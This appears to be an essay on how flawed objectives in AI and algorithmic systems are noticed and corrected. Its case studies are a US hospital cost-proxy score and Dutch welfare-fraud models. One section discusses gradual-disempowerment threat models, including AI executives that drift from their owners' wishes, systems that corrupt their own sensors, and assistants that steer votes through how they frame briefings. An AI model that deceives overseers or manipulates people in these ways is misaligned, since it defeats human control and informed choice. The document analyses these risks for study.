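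Such markets can still work. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer set out conditions under which they do. An expert diagnoses a customer's problem and sells either a cheap remedy, which solves only minor problems, or an expensive one, which solves both minor and major ones. The remedies cost the expert c_L and c_H to provide, and the customer pays p_L or p_H. If customers can at least verify which remedy they received, an expert has no reason to recommend the wrong one when both bring the same profit:

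p_H − c_H = p_L − c_L

A software firm might charge the council €15,000 for an adjustment that costs it €10,000, and €65,000 for a full redesign that costs it €60,000. It makes €5,000 either way, so it has no financial reason to recommend the wrong one. If it charged €90,000 for the redesign, it would make €30,000 and would want to recommend it to everyone. Customers who understand this can avoid firms whose prices make one remedy more profitable than another, even though they can't judge the diagnosis. Another solution is to make the expert legally liable whenever a problem remains unsolved. The expert then won't sell a remedy that is too weak, and charging the same price for every remedy removes the temptation to sell one that is too strong. Both solutions also require customers to be alike and to stay with the expert who made the diagnosis.

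These results help with some AI products. A council can verify that a passenger survey took place and pay for it separately, so that the software firm gains nothing by skipping it. But liability fails if nobody can show that the problem remains, as with a metric-invisible flaw. The model also assumes that the expert knows what the customer needs. The firm that sells the timetable system may not know that it drops stops where passengers board slowly. The firm could charge fair prices and give its honest opinion, and the council would still have the wrong timetable.

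Competition is therefore most useful once somebody can measure the hidden quality. If a patients' group published a yearly ranking of bus networks by how many people could reach a doctor within half an hour, software firms would have a reason to compete on it. Firms could then optimise for the ranking too, so the group would have to keep checking whether the ranking still reflected what patients need.

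### Asking an assistant what is going wrong

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano objected to the story in which well-informed boards lose control of their companies to competition. He argued that the automated companies would have to be misaligned in the ordinary sense. In his view, an automated chief executive that served the shareholders would explain to the board what was going wrong, and if food and oxygen were running out, it would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. He considers a system that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants to be a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

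On this view, people can ask AI to help them understand a complicated world. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined someone asking an assistant what is going to happen, hearing that it will be bad, and asking what to do about it. The answer could include new ways for companies or countries to make agreements with each other. A commenter under Critch's post made the related point that people could have even an uncooperative AI system design cooperative ones, so long as it did what its user wanted.

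Another participant there applied the argument to governments, saying that a handful of them account for enough of the world economy to force a slowdown. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. Governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and honest advisers would tell leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humanity died out this century. He put the chance of a single system taking over the world at about 3% at most.

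One commenter on *What failure looks like* expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it immediately to build better-aligned AI and to undo existing damage, such as that done by social media feeds that maximise clicks. Another thought more capable systems would also help people reason better. Christiano himself suggested that weaker AI systems could detect early signs that a stronger one was corrupting its sensors, and that this would prevent the most overt failures for a long time.

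Ignorant owners sometimes do well even without such advice. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that shareholders know very little about what their companies do and still generally get the profits. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α can be high even when E is close to zero. But a participant in the discussion of Critch's post had noted that a company can serve its share price without serving its shareholders. Someone who owns shares in a company that poisons her town may lose more from the poison than she gains from the shares.

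### Advice that people can't use

Critch answered Christiano with a story about a company board that gives up oversight to keep up with rivals. At first the automated chief executive checks regularly with the board, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down while its rivals speed up, so the board tells the chief executive to stop consulting it. The chief executive honestly warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every company's board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but they fail to agree on it, so the warning doesn't help.

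He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Numbers very close to 1 can behave very differently from 1 itself, since 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

Here each decision keeps 99.99% of the alignment that the previous one left. The calculation depends on the assumption that losses multiply and nobody repairs them. If a board restored full alignment after every 1,000 decisions, it would never fall below about 0.90. Regular meetings would help a great deal if the board could use them to find out what had gone wrong.

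This may be where Christiano and Critch really differ. One participant guessed that Critch thinks such meetings will stay fairly easy to hold but become too slow for a competitive company, while Christiano thinks they will become much harder as systems grow more capable. If Critch is right, governments could solve much of the problem by requiring every company to hold the meetings. But the board would learn nothing from required meetings if Christiano is right, unless the systems were already trying to tell it the truth.

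According to a reply under *What failure looks like*, somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to improve alignment. Asking them works if people can check the solutions they produce, but people who could do that would find it fairly easy to supervise AI in the first place. The difficult case is when people can't check the answers, as with Christiano's watchdogs, whose warnings nobody could assess.

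The commenter who imagined the conversation with the assistant also gave a pessimistic answer, called the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". If people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't create it. They may prefer to keep their beliefs, avoid a quarrel or not think too hard, and an assistant that respects these wishes does what its user wants even if the user ends up miserable. When a choice has both good and bad effects, the assistant can also change what people prefer by deciding which effects to emphasise.

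Shortly before an election, for example, councillors might want to hear that the timetable is a success, but also want sick people to reach the hospital. An assistant could satisfy the first wish by opening its briefing with record punctuality and putting the information about patients in an appendix, or the second by opening with the patients. That choice may change how the councillors vote, even if both briefings contain the same facts.

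Developers could build assistants that favour the wishes people would endorse after careful thought. The commenter welcomed this idea but raised several worries. Companies and users who aren't yet wise would decide whether to build and buy such assistants, and which wishes a person would endorse is a difficult philosophical question. An assistant designed to make people wiser would also change what they want, so they would no longer fully control it, and its designers would have to get it right the first time. The commenter had possible answers to each worry but left the matter undecided.

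Other participants disagreed about how much damage conflicting preferences would do. One feared that a powerful system working from inconsistent values could produce almost any outcome, but noted that existing AI systems already extrapolate people's values a good deal, sometimes with surprisingly sane results. Another replied that a system that follows instructions could be told not to extrapolate to conclusions that harm people. A third thought that people who ignore good advice would lose influence only once, to those who follow it. Even if only 1% of people listened, this participant argued, humanity would keep about 1% of its influence over the future, and the listeners could teach the rest.

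Even a helpful assistant with a receptive user needs evidence. If its only data are punctuality figures, it can't detect that patients have stopped travelling, however honest it is. But a good assistant could point out that nobody has counted the people who no longer ride, and suggest a survey. That would be more useful to the council than praise for the timetable. The councillors wouldn't need any expertise to understand the suggestion, but they would have to pay for the survey before they knew whether anything was wrong.

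### Who should find the flaws, and how quickly

Most of these writers don't say how long a correction should take. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI will transform society "over decades", which leaves time for slow corrections. But the writers' arguments imply different things about who should notice a flawed objective and when.

| Argument | Who notices the flaw | When | What would count against it |
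| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions | Auditors, regulators, courts and professionals | Early in deployment, before the harm is widespread | Official checks pass a harmful system for years |
| Competition | Rivals, customers, insurers and investors | As soon as exposing it pays | Competitors copy the flaw, or profits rise because of it |
| AI advice | The people in charge, by asking their assistants | Soon after someone asks | Assistants miss the flaw, or people can't tell good warnings from bad ones |
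| Silent accumulation | Outsiders with independent measurement, if anyone | Quickly for visible harm, after years or never for the rest | Ordinary monitoring regularly finds flaws that the main metrics miss |

A fair test has to measure separately how long people take to notice a harm after it starts and how long they then take to repair it. Air traffic control is slow only at repair. Even a system that is quick at both may keep its flawed objective.

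Documented cases are biased in favour of the optimists, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can write about it. These cases can show who found a flaw, what evidence they used and how long it took, but not how many flaws remain undiscovered. To estimate that number, researchers have to plant flaws and count how many the auditors miss.

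## A hospital score that measured cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals offer care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses a team of nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who would benefit most. In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one of the most widely used products gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier White patients. The hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

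By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools like this one to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Any hospital could have stopped using the score at any time.

### Why the score looked accurate and fair

The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, to predict total medical spending the next year. It also used age and sex, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

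Cost was a reasonable proxy because sick people usually cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) explained that no dataset contains a variable called "future health needs", so developers chose one that datasets do contain. The rest of the industry had made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

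The score was also fair by that measure. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so a manager who worried about discrimination and looked only at those two percentages might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients.

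### Two patients with the same illnesses

Suppose that Ruth and Carol both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease, all equally severe. Ruth lives near a clinic and sees her specialists regularly, and her care cost $9,000 last year. Carol has no car and loses pay whenever she visits a doctor, so she goes less often, and her care cost $4,000. The software has learned from past patients that

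next year's cost = $1,000 + 0.9 × last year's cost

This gives Ruth a score of $9,100 and Carol a score of $4,600. If the hospital offers a place to everyone above $8,000, only Ruth gets a nurse. A year later, each has cost exactly what the software predicted, so anyone who compares the predictions with the bills finds no error. If each further illness added $1,500 to Carol's predicted cost, she would need three more to qualify, and would then have the same score as Ruth with twice as many illnesses.

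The same thing happens to whole groups. Suppose that a patient with H illnesses costs kH dollars, where k is lower for Black patients (k_B) than for White patients (k_W) because they receive less care for the same illnesses. If the software predicts cost perfectly, a Black and a White patient with equal scores have equal costs, so k_B H_B = k_W H_W, and therefore

H_B / H_W = k_W / k_B

The ratio is greater than 1, so the Black patient is sicker. Predicting cost more accurately cannot fix this, because the calculation already assumes perfect predictions.

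Giving a model more inputs can even make the selection worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returns to this case, training simple and complex models to predict future cost and then testing how well they identify patients who will have at least three chronic diseases. It concludes that when developers have only a proxy to train on, leaving out some inputs can make a score both more accurate about need and more equitable. A developer who judged the models by how well they predicted cost would have no reason to leave inputs out.

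### What the medical records showed

Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital who were enrolled in risk-based insurance contracts from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. They linked each patient's score to diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and insurance claims.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in White patients with the same score. The difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a difference of about 30% in mortality.

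Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other causes, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices.

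To estimate how many places the flaw had misdirected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year, data that no software could have had in advance.

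In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data, changing only what each one had to predict, and tested them on the remaining third.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
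| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but it also made the model worse at finding expensive patients. A company that switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse in an evaluation like the actuaries', so competition gave companies a reason to keep the flawed target.

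### Doctors, hospitals and the missing comparison

Doctors' discretion corrected very little of the score's bias, although they could enrol patients whom the software had not selected automatically and had medical records to help them decide. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have made it 26.9%. The flaw was hard for doctors to notice because they see one patient at a time, and it appears only when someone compares thousands of patients with equal scores.

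*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that other groups may also have lacked the knowledge to spot the problem. Data scientists may not have realised how strongly unequal access to care would affect a score based on cost, and compliance teams may not have known how to audit the score for differences between groups.

To find the flaw, someone had to compare scores with patients' actual health, separately by race. A hospital that used the software had the medical records to do this, but outside researchers seldom do. Because most large commercial algorithms are proprietary, outside researchers can often show that a disparity exists but have to guess at its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, predictions and objective, as well as the health outcomes. The laboratory results were an independent measure of health, since nobody had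 trained the software to predict them. The researchers were also independent, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis.

Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. A health economist who knew this and knew that the score predicted cost could have guessed the result without seeing any data. But the earliest scores in the study date from 2013, so the flaw went unreported for about six years, and for longer if hospitals were using the software before then.

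### Changing the target

Of the four steps of correction, noticing the flaw took years, but tracing it was unusually easy because the researchers knew the software's objective. They then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 insured patients. The manufacturer found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The national result answers much of the concern that the original finding came from a single hospital.

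The researchers and the manufacturer kept the existing data, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the paper appeared, the researchers were working without pay on a better version.

This repair changed the objective itself, which a rule reserving more places for Black patients would not have done. It also helps other people who get less care than they need, such as the poor and rural patients Obermeyer named in his testimony as victims of the same flaw. But the index still included cost, and the count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because an illness enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Carol stays away from doctors for long enough, the new score may underestimate her illness too.

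This case supports some optimism about oversight. Independent researchers found a serious flaw, the manufacturer confirmed it, and a prototype removed most of it without new technology. But the discovery depended on researchers who had unusual access and chose to look at this product. Normal use of the software would not have prompted an investigation, and professional evaluators had examined it three years earlier using the same measure that hid the flaw.

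### Whether anyone replaced the old score

New York's regulators responded on 25 October 2019, the day the journal issue came out. MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, developed by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. According to Government Technology, the state's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth's chief executive to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. US senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also wrote to major health insurers.

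In February 2024, more than four years later, Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee that he had rebuilt the algorithm with the company's technical team, but did not know whether the company was now selling the rebuilt version or the original (*Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, hearing transcript, 2026). None of the companies with similar products had publicly said that they had stopped using them for health decisions. He believed that cost-predicting algorithms were still in use, and had seen no evidence that anyone had withdrawn them.

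Obermeyer did not tell the senators how many hospitals still used the old scores. Although he had discovered the flaw and helped to repair it, he couldn't tell whether the repair had reached patients. A hospital buying such a product might not know either. He wrote in his testimony that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He wanted public programmes such as Medicare, which insures older Americans, to pay for an algorithm only if its developer states exactly what it predicts, and to have the predictions tested on independent data. Buyers could then judge a product without examining its internal workings.

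*NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) describes guidance that New York's financial regulator adopted in July 2024. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that insurers must check whether their systems discriminate unfairly and look for a less biased alternative if a system affects one group disproportionately. The guidance covers decisions about whom to insure and what to charge, whereas the score in the 2019 study decided which patients would get extra care.

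Federal policy has moved in the other direction. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule that stops the US health department from using disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law for federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Without that test, it would be hard to challenge a score that excluded race and wasn't designed to disadvantage Black patients.

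The evidence may also become harder to collect. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that in July 2025 federal officials stopped collecting some of the race and ethnicity data they had used for Medicare. A hospital can still run an audit like the 2019 one if it keeps its own records of patients' race, as the hospital in the 2019 study did. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that health-system leaders have the most direct leverage because they decide which tools to buy, deploy and monitor. He offers a checklist for auditing products before purchase and model contract clauses for vendors. These could work well if hospitals use them to check what a score predicts.

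### Audits that look for race in the wrong place

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how many medical institutions have recently tried to reduce bias by removing race from their formulas. This would not have helped here, since the software never used race. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes later guidance by Obermeyer and colleagues to examine an algorithm's target before its inputs. An algorithm whose target is a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs, but including race may even improve the prediction when the target is right.

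An audit from October 2026 found that a team of AI models can also treat patients differently by race, even when its members pass the usual checks of accuracy and group averages. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes the experiment, in which Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher C. Yang built 20 teams of models to assess emergency patients. They made several copies of each of 120 real hospital cases, changing only the word for the patient's race. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams treated the version labelled Black as more urgent, and in the other three they rated all versions equally urgent.

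These were experimental teams, and it isn't clear which patients would be worse off if a hospital used them. But the audit's speed is encouraging, because researchers can run it before any hospital buys the system, without waiting years for medical outcomes. The same audit would have missed the flaw in the 2019 score, however. Changing Carol's race would have left her score at $4,600, because the software never received her race. Her disadvantage came from missed appointments, and an auditor would have had to compare her health with Ruth's to see it.

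## Two Dutch systems for finding welfare fraud

Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefits found out immediately, unlike patients passed over by the hospital score, who would probably never have learned that the score existed. The tax authority stopped paying the parents and demanded back what it had already paid. Over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). During those years the finance minister could have changed how officials worked, and parliament could have changed the law.

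That article, by journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, is mainly about Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam developed to screen welfare applications. The city tested it for bias, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it the same year.

### How the tax authority chose whom to check

The Dutch government covers part of what working parents spend on registered childcare, up to 96% for families with low incomes and a third for those with high incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount afterwards, so a family that has received too much must return the difference.

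In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began using a risk-classification model to decide which applications its staff should check. The head of its benefits division said the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains how the model worked. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model then scored each new application from 0 to 1 by comparing it with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each month officials manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores.

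One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Foreign nationality alone didn't produce a high score, but it raised the score of someone who also matched other indicators. The tax authority had included this indicator because of the results of earlier checks. Those results are weak evidence if officials had checked foreigners more often, since they would then have found more of foreigners' mistakes.

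The regulator concluded that the indicator was discriminatory. Foreigners who live in the Netherlands legally may receive the benefit, and the model could have used an indicator for legal residence instead of treating every foreigner as a higher risk.

An official who received one of the selected files could look at what the parent had entered, ask for documents and hold back payment in the meantime. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) adds that the same official could label the parent a fraudster. Officials had formal authority over each file, but they could not see which indicators had produced the score, so they couldn't tell whether a parent's foreign nationality had contributed to the file's selection.

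The tax authority removed the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict mistakes. The authority explained that better public information and an improved application form had made mistakes less common. The removal was routine maintenance, which would have kept the discriminatory indicator if it had still helped to predict mistakes.

### A €50 mistake and a €14,400 debt

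The model selected people for a check, but the law and the tax authority's policies determined what a mistake would cost them. Amnesty International explains that the tax authority could take back all the benefits a family had received if a signature was missing or the parents had not paid their own contribution in full.

Suppose a low-income family has a childcare bill of €15,000 and receives €14,400 (96%) in benefits. It should pay the other €600 itself but pays only €550. A proportionate rule might cost the family about €50, but the tax authority could demand the full €14,400. If an official had also labelled the parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, they were automatically labelled as having acted with deliberate intent or gross negligence too, and could no longer repay in instalments. A rich family that made the same mistake with the same bill would owe about €5,000,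 because it had received less in benefits.

The model probably didn't select most of the victims. If it sent officials 100 applications a month for six years, it sent 7,200 in total. Even if every check ended in a false accusation, these would account for only about a fifth of the nearly 35,000 parents. Officials also chose people in other ways. A team that looked for organised fraud often investigated whole childcare organisations, and after a warning about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials retrieved data on all applicants with Ghanaian nationality, more than 6,000 people. Amnesty International does not blame the model for all the harm either.

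A model that ignored nationality would have spread the checks more fairly, but it would still have selected families for checks by officials who could bankrupt them over a signature. Most of the flawed objective came from people. The regulator traces the growing emphasis on fraud after 2011 partly to political choices, which a widely publicised fraud by a criminal gang then reinforced. The model used the officials' idea of an incorrect application and helped them find more such applications.

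According to Amnesty International, the tax authority also had to show that it recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new methods. By that measure, taking €14,400 from an innocent family counted as success.

This case shows that harm can be visible to victims without being visible to officials. Parents and their lawyers knew that the parents had lost their savings or their home, but the same events appeared as recovered money in the figures that justified the programme. The flaw was therefore metric-invisible, even though thousands of people could have described it.

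### From the first warnings to the cabinet's resignation

When parents asked what they had done wrong, the tax authority often gave no answer, and it consistently refused to explain its decisions. The regulator and Amnesty International record that other people gradually took up the matter.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | The tax authority starts using the model. |
| 2016–2017 | Four public bodies warn that the benefits system can quickly get people into serious financial trouble. |
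| April 2017 | The data protection regulator receives a tip about the use of applicants' nationality. |
| July 2017 | The tax authority tells the regulator that it does not use nationality to select people for extra checks. |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman reports that the tax authority treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. |
| October 2018 | The tax authority drops the nationality indicator. |
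| April 2019 | The head of the benefits division admits that the 2017 statement was wrong or incomplete. |
| 2019 | The scandal receives wide attention in the press and parliament. |
| July 2020 | The regulator reports discrimination, and parliament appoints a committee of inquiry. |
| December 2020 | The committee calls the injustice unprecedented. |
| January 2021 | The cabinet resigns. |

The ombudsman's report came about four years after the model went into use, and the cabinet resigned almost three and a half years after the report. Lack of evidence explains only part of this delay. The ombudsman had reached the right conclusion by looking at what happened to families, which was evidence independent of the tax authority's financial results. But 232 families could look like an isolated group, and the responsible ministers took years to acknowledge how many others there were.

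The regulator lost time by first asking the tax authority what it was doing. Journalists helped make the issue public. Computable describes joint reporting by the broadcaster RTL and the newspaper Trouw on suspected ethnic profiling and the regulator's inquiry into it. In April 2019 the regulator's inspectors visited the tax authority, questioned staff and demanded the model's scorecards, which listed the indicators and their weights. The scorecards showed that the model had used nationality since at least March 2016. The tax authority said it had done so since 2013, but the regulator could not check this because the authority had kept no records of the earlier training.

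The finance minister accepted the findings and said that nationality should never have been used. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator fined him €2.75 million for keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file, using nationality in the model and using it to search for organised fraud. *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a timeline of privacy cases by the law firm Holla, lists a second fine of €3.7 million in April 2022 for a register of suspected fraudsters that the tax authority had kept unlawfully for years.

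By then the tax authority had stopped using nationality in these ways, but that had not settled whether its other selection tools were fair. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) records that in August 2025 the regulator asked the tax authority for a plan to test those tools against the law, including European rules on automated decisions. In March 2026, according to its letter *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), the regulator was still supervising the tax authority more closely than usual.

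The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, and almost six years after the resignation it is still compensating families. Its September 2026 progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), said that officials had completed nearly all the full assessments and that payments for additional damage were speeding up. The target is to finish by the end of 2027. One of the two routes for additional damage handles about 300 applications a month but needs to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

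A month later, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government would probably miss the target and that each year of delay would cost about €200 million. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports a budget of nearly €12 billion for the whole operation, with thousands of objections still pending. Claims may also increase. In December, members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* about a ruling that the state is liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

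### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and wanted to avoid the mistakes of earlier systems. The city's caseworkers read every new welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped Smart Check could take over the first screening, send fewer people to the investigators and find a larger share of real errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

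Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the Smart Check model and the journalists' own tests of it. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual characteristics. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and recommended an investigation if the risk score was above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal someone's ethnic background.

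The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so it reflected caseworkers' earlier choices about whom to investigate. The city admitted that its labels were partly subjective. More than half of the cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

To test the model for bias, the city had to decide what to compare. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model:

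| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. By the last it treated Dutch applicants worse, since a flag against a Dutch person was more often a mistake. If s is the share of a group that the model flags and f is the share that it flags wrongly, the last measure is

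d = f / s

Making f equal for two groups therefore makes d equal only if the model flags both groups equally often. If f were 15% for both groups and the model still flagged 34.6% of Dutch and 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants, d would be 43% for Dutch applicants and 28% for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise f because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

### The bias that changed direction

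The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then checked those it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

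Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers in the same way and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, the city might have treated the human process as a neutral standard.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more weight to cases that had not. They did the opposite for Western applicants. The model then learned a weaker link between the characteristics that non-Western applicants tended to share and the need for investigation. Almost all of the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants disappeared, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

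The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 that includes people on benefits, objected. Its criticism led the city to drop age and other characteristics from the model, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unequal treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women.

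The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, and the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more applications for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding those that deserved it. The original bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men.

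Cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold did not explain why the bias had changed direction.

Chance may have contributed to the gap. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (80 of 800) and about 98 women. Even if the model treated men and women identically, a gap at least that large would appear in about one pilot in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, which fits the evidence.

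His team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

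### What Amsterdam had that the tax authority lacked

Amsterdam stopped its model about three months after the pilot, mainly because the city had counted wrongful flags and compared them between groups. An official could see from a table of these results that the model was failing. The tax authority had not assessed the risk of discrimination before it introduced its model, and it judged its fraud detection partly by the money recovered, which would not have shown officials this kind of failure.

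The city could also stop without much disruption, because it still had its caseworkers and no budget depended on the money that Smart Check would recover. The childcare scandal probably helped too, because politicians had learned from it that a biased algorithm could end careers. Amsterdam therefore supports the claim that people fix visible harms, but this harm was visible to officials partly because tens of thousands of families had already suffered from an earlier harm that officials could not see.

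The Participation Council's experience was closer to that of the Dutch parents, who had also told officials what was wrong long before the officials acted. People who lived on benefits objected in March 2022, but the city stopped the project only 20 months later, when its own figures showed a problem.

The city also missed a bias against full-time parents. Lighthouse Reports asked it to run further tests and found that the model wrongly flagged these parents more often than other applicants. The reweighting had widened this gap while narrowing the one between nationalities. The city confirmed that its own analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. If the pilot had shown fair results for nationality and gender, the city might have adopted a model that was unfair to parents. The journalists found the problem because Amsterdam had given them the code and agreed to run their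 tests on its confidential data. According to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, other agencies had taken months or years to hand over such material.

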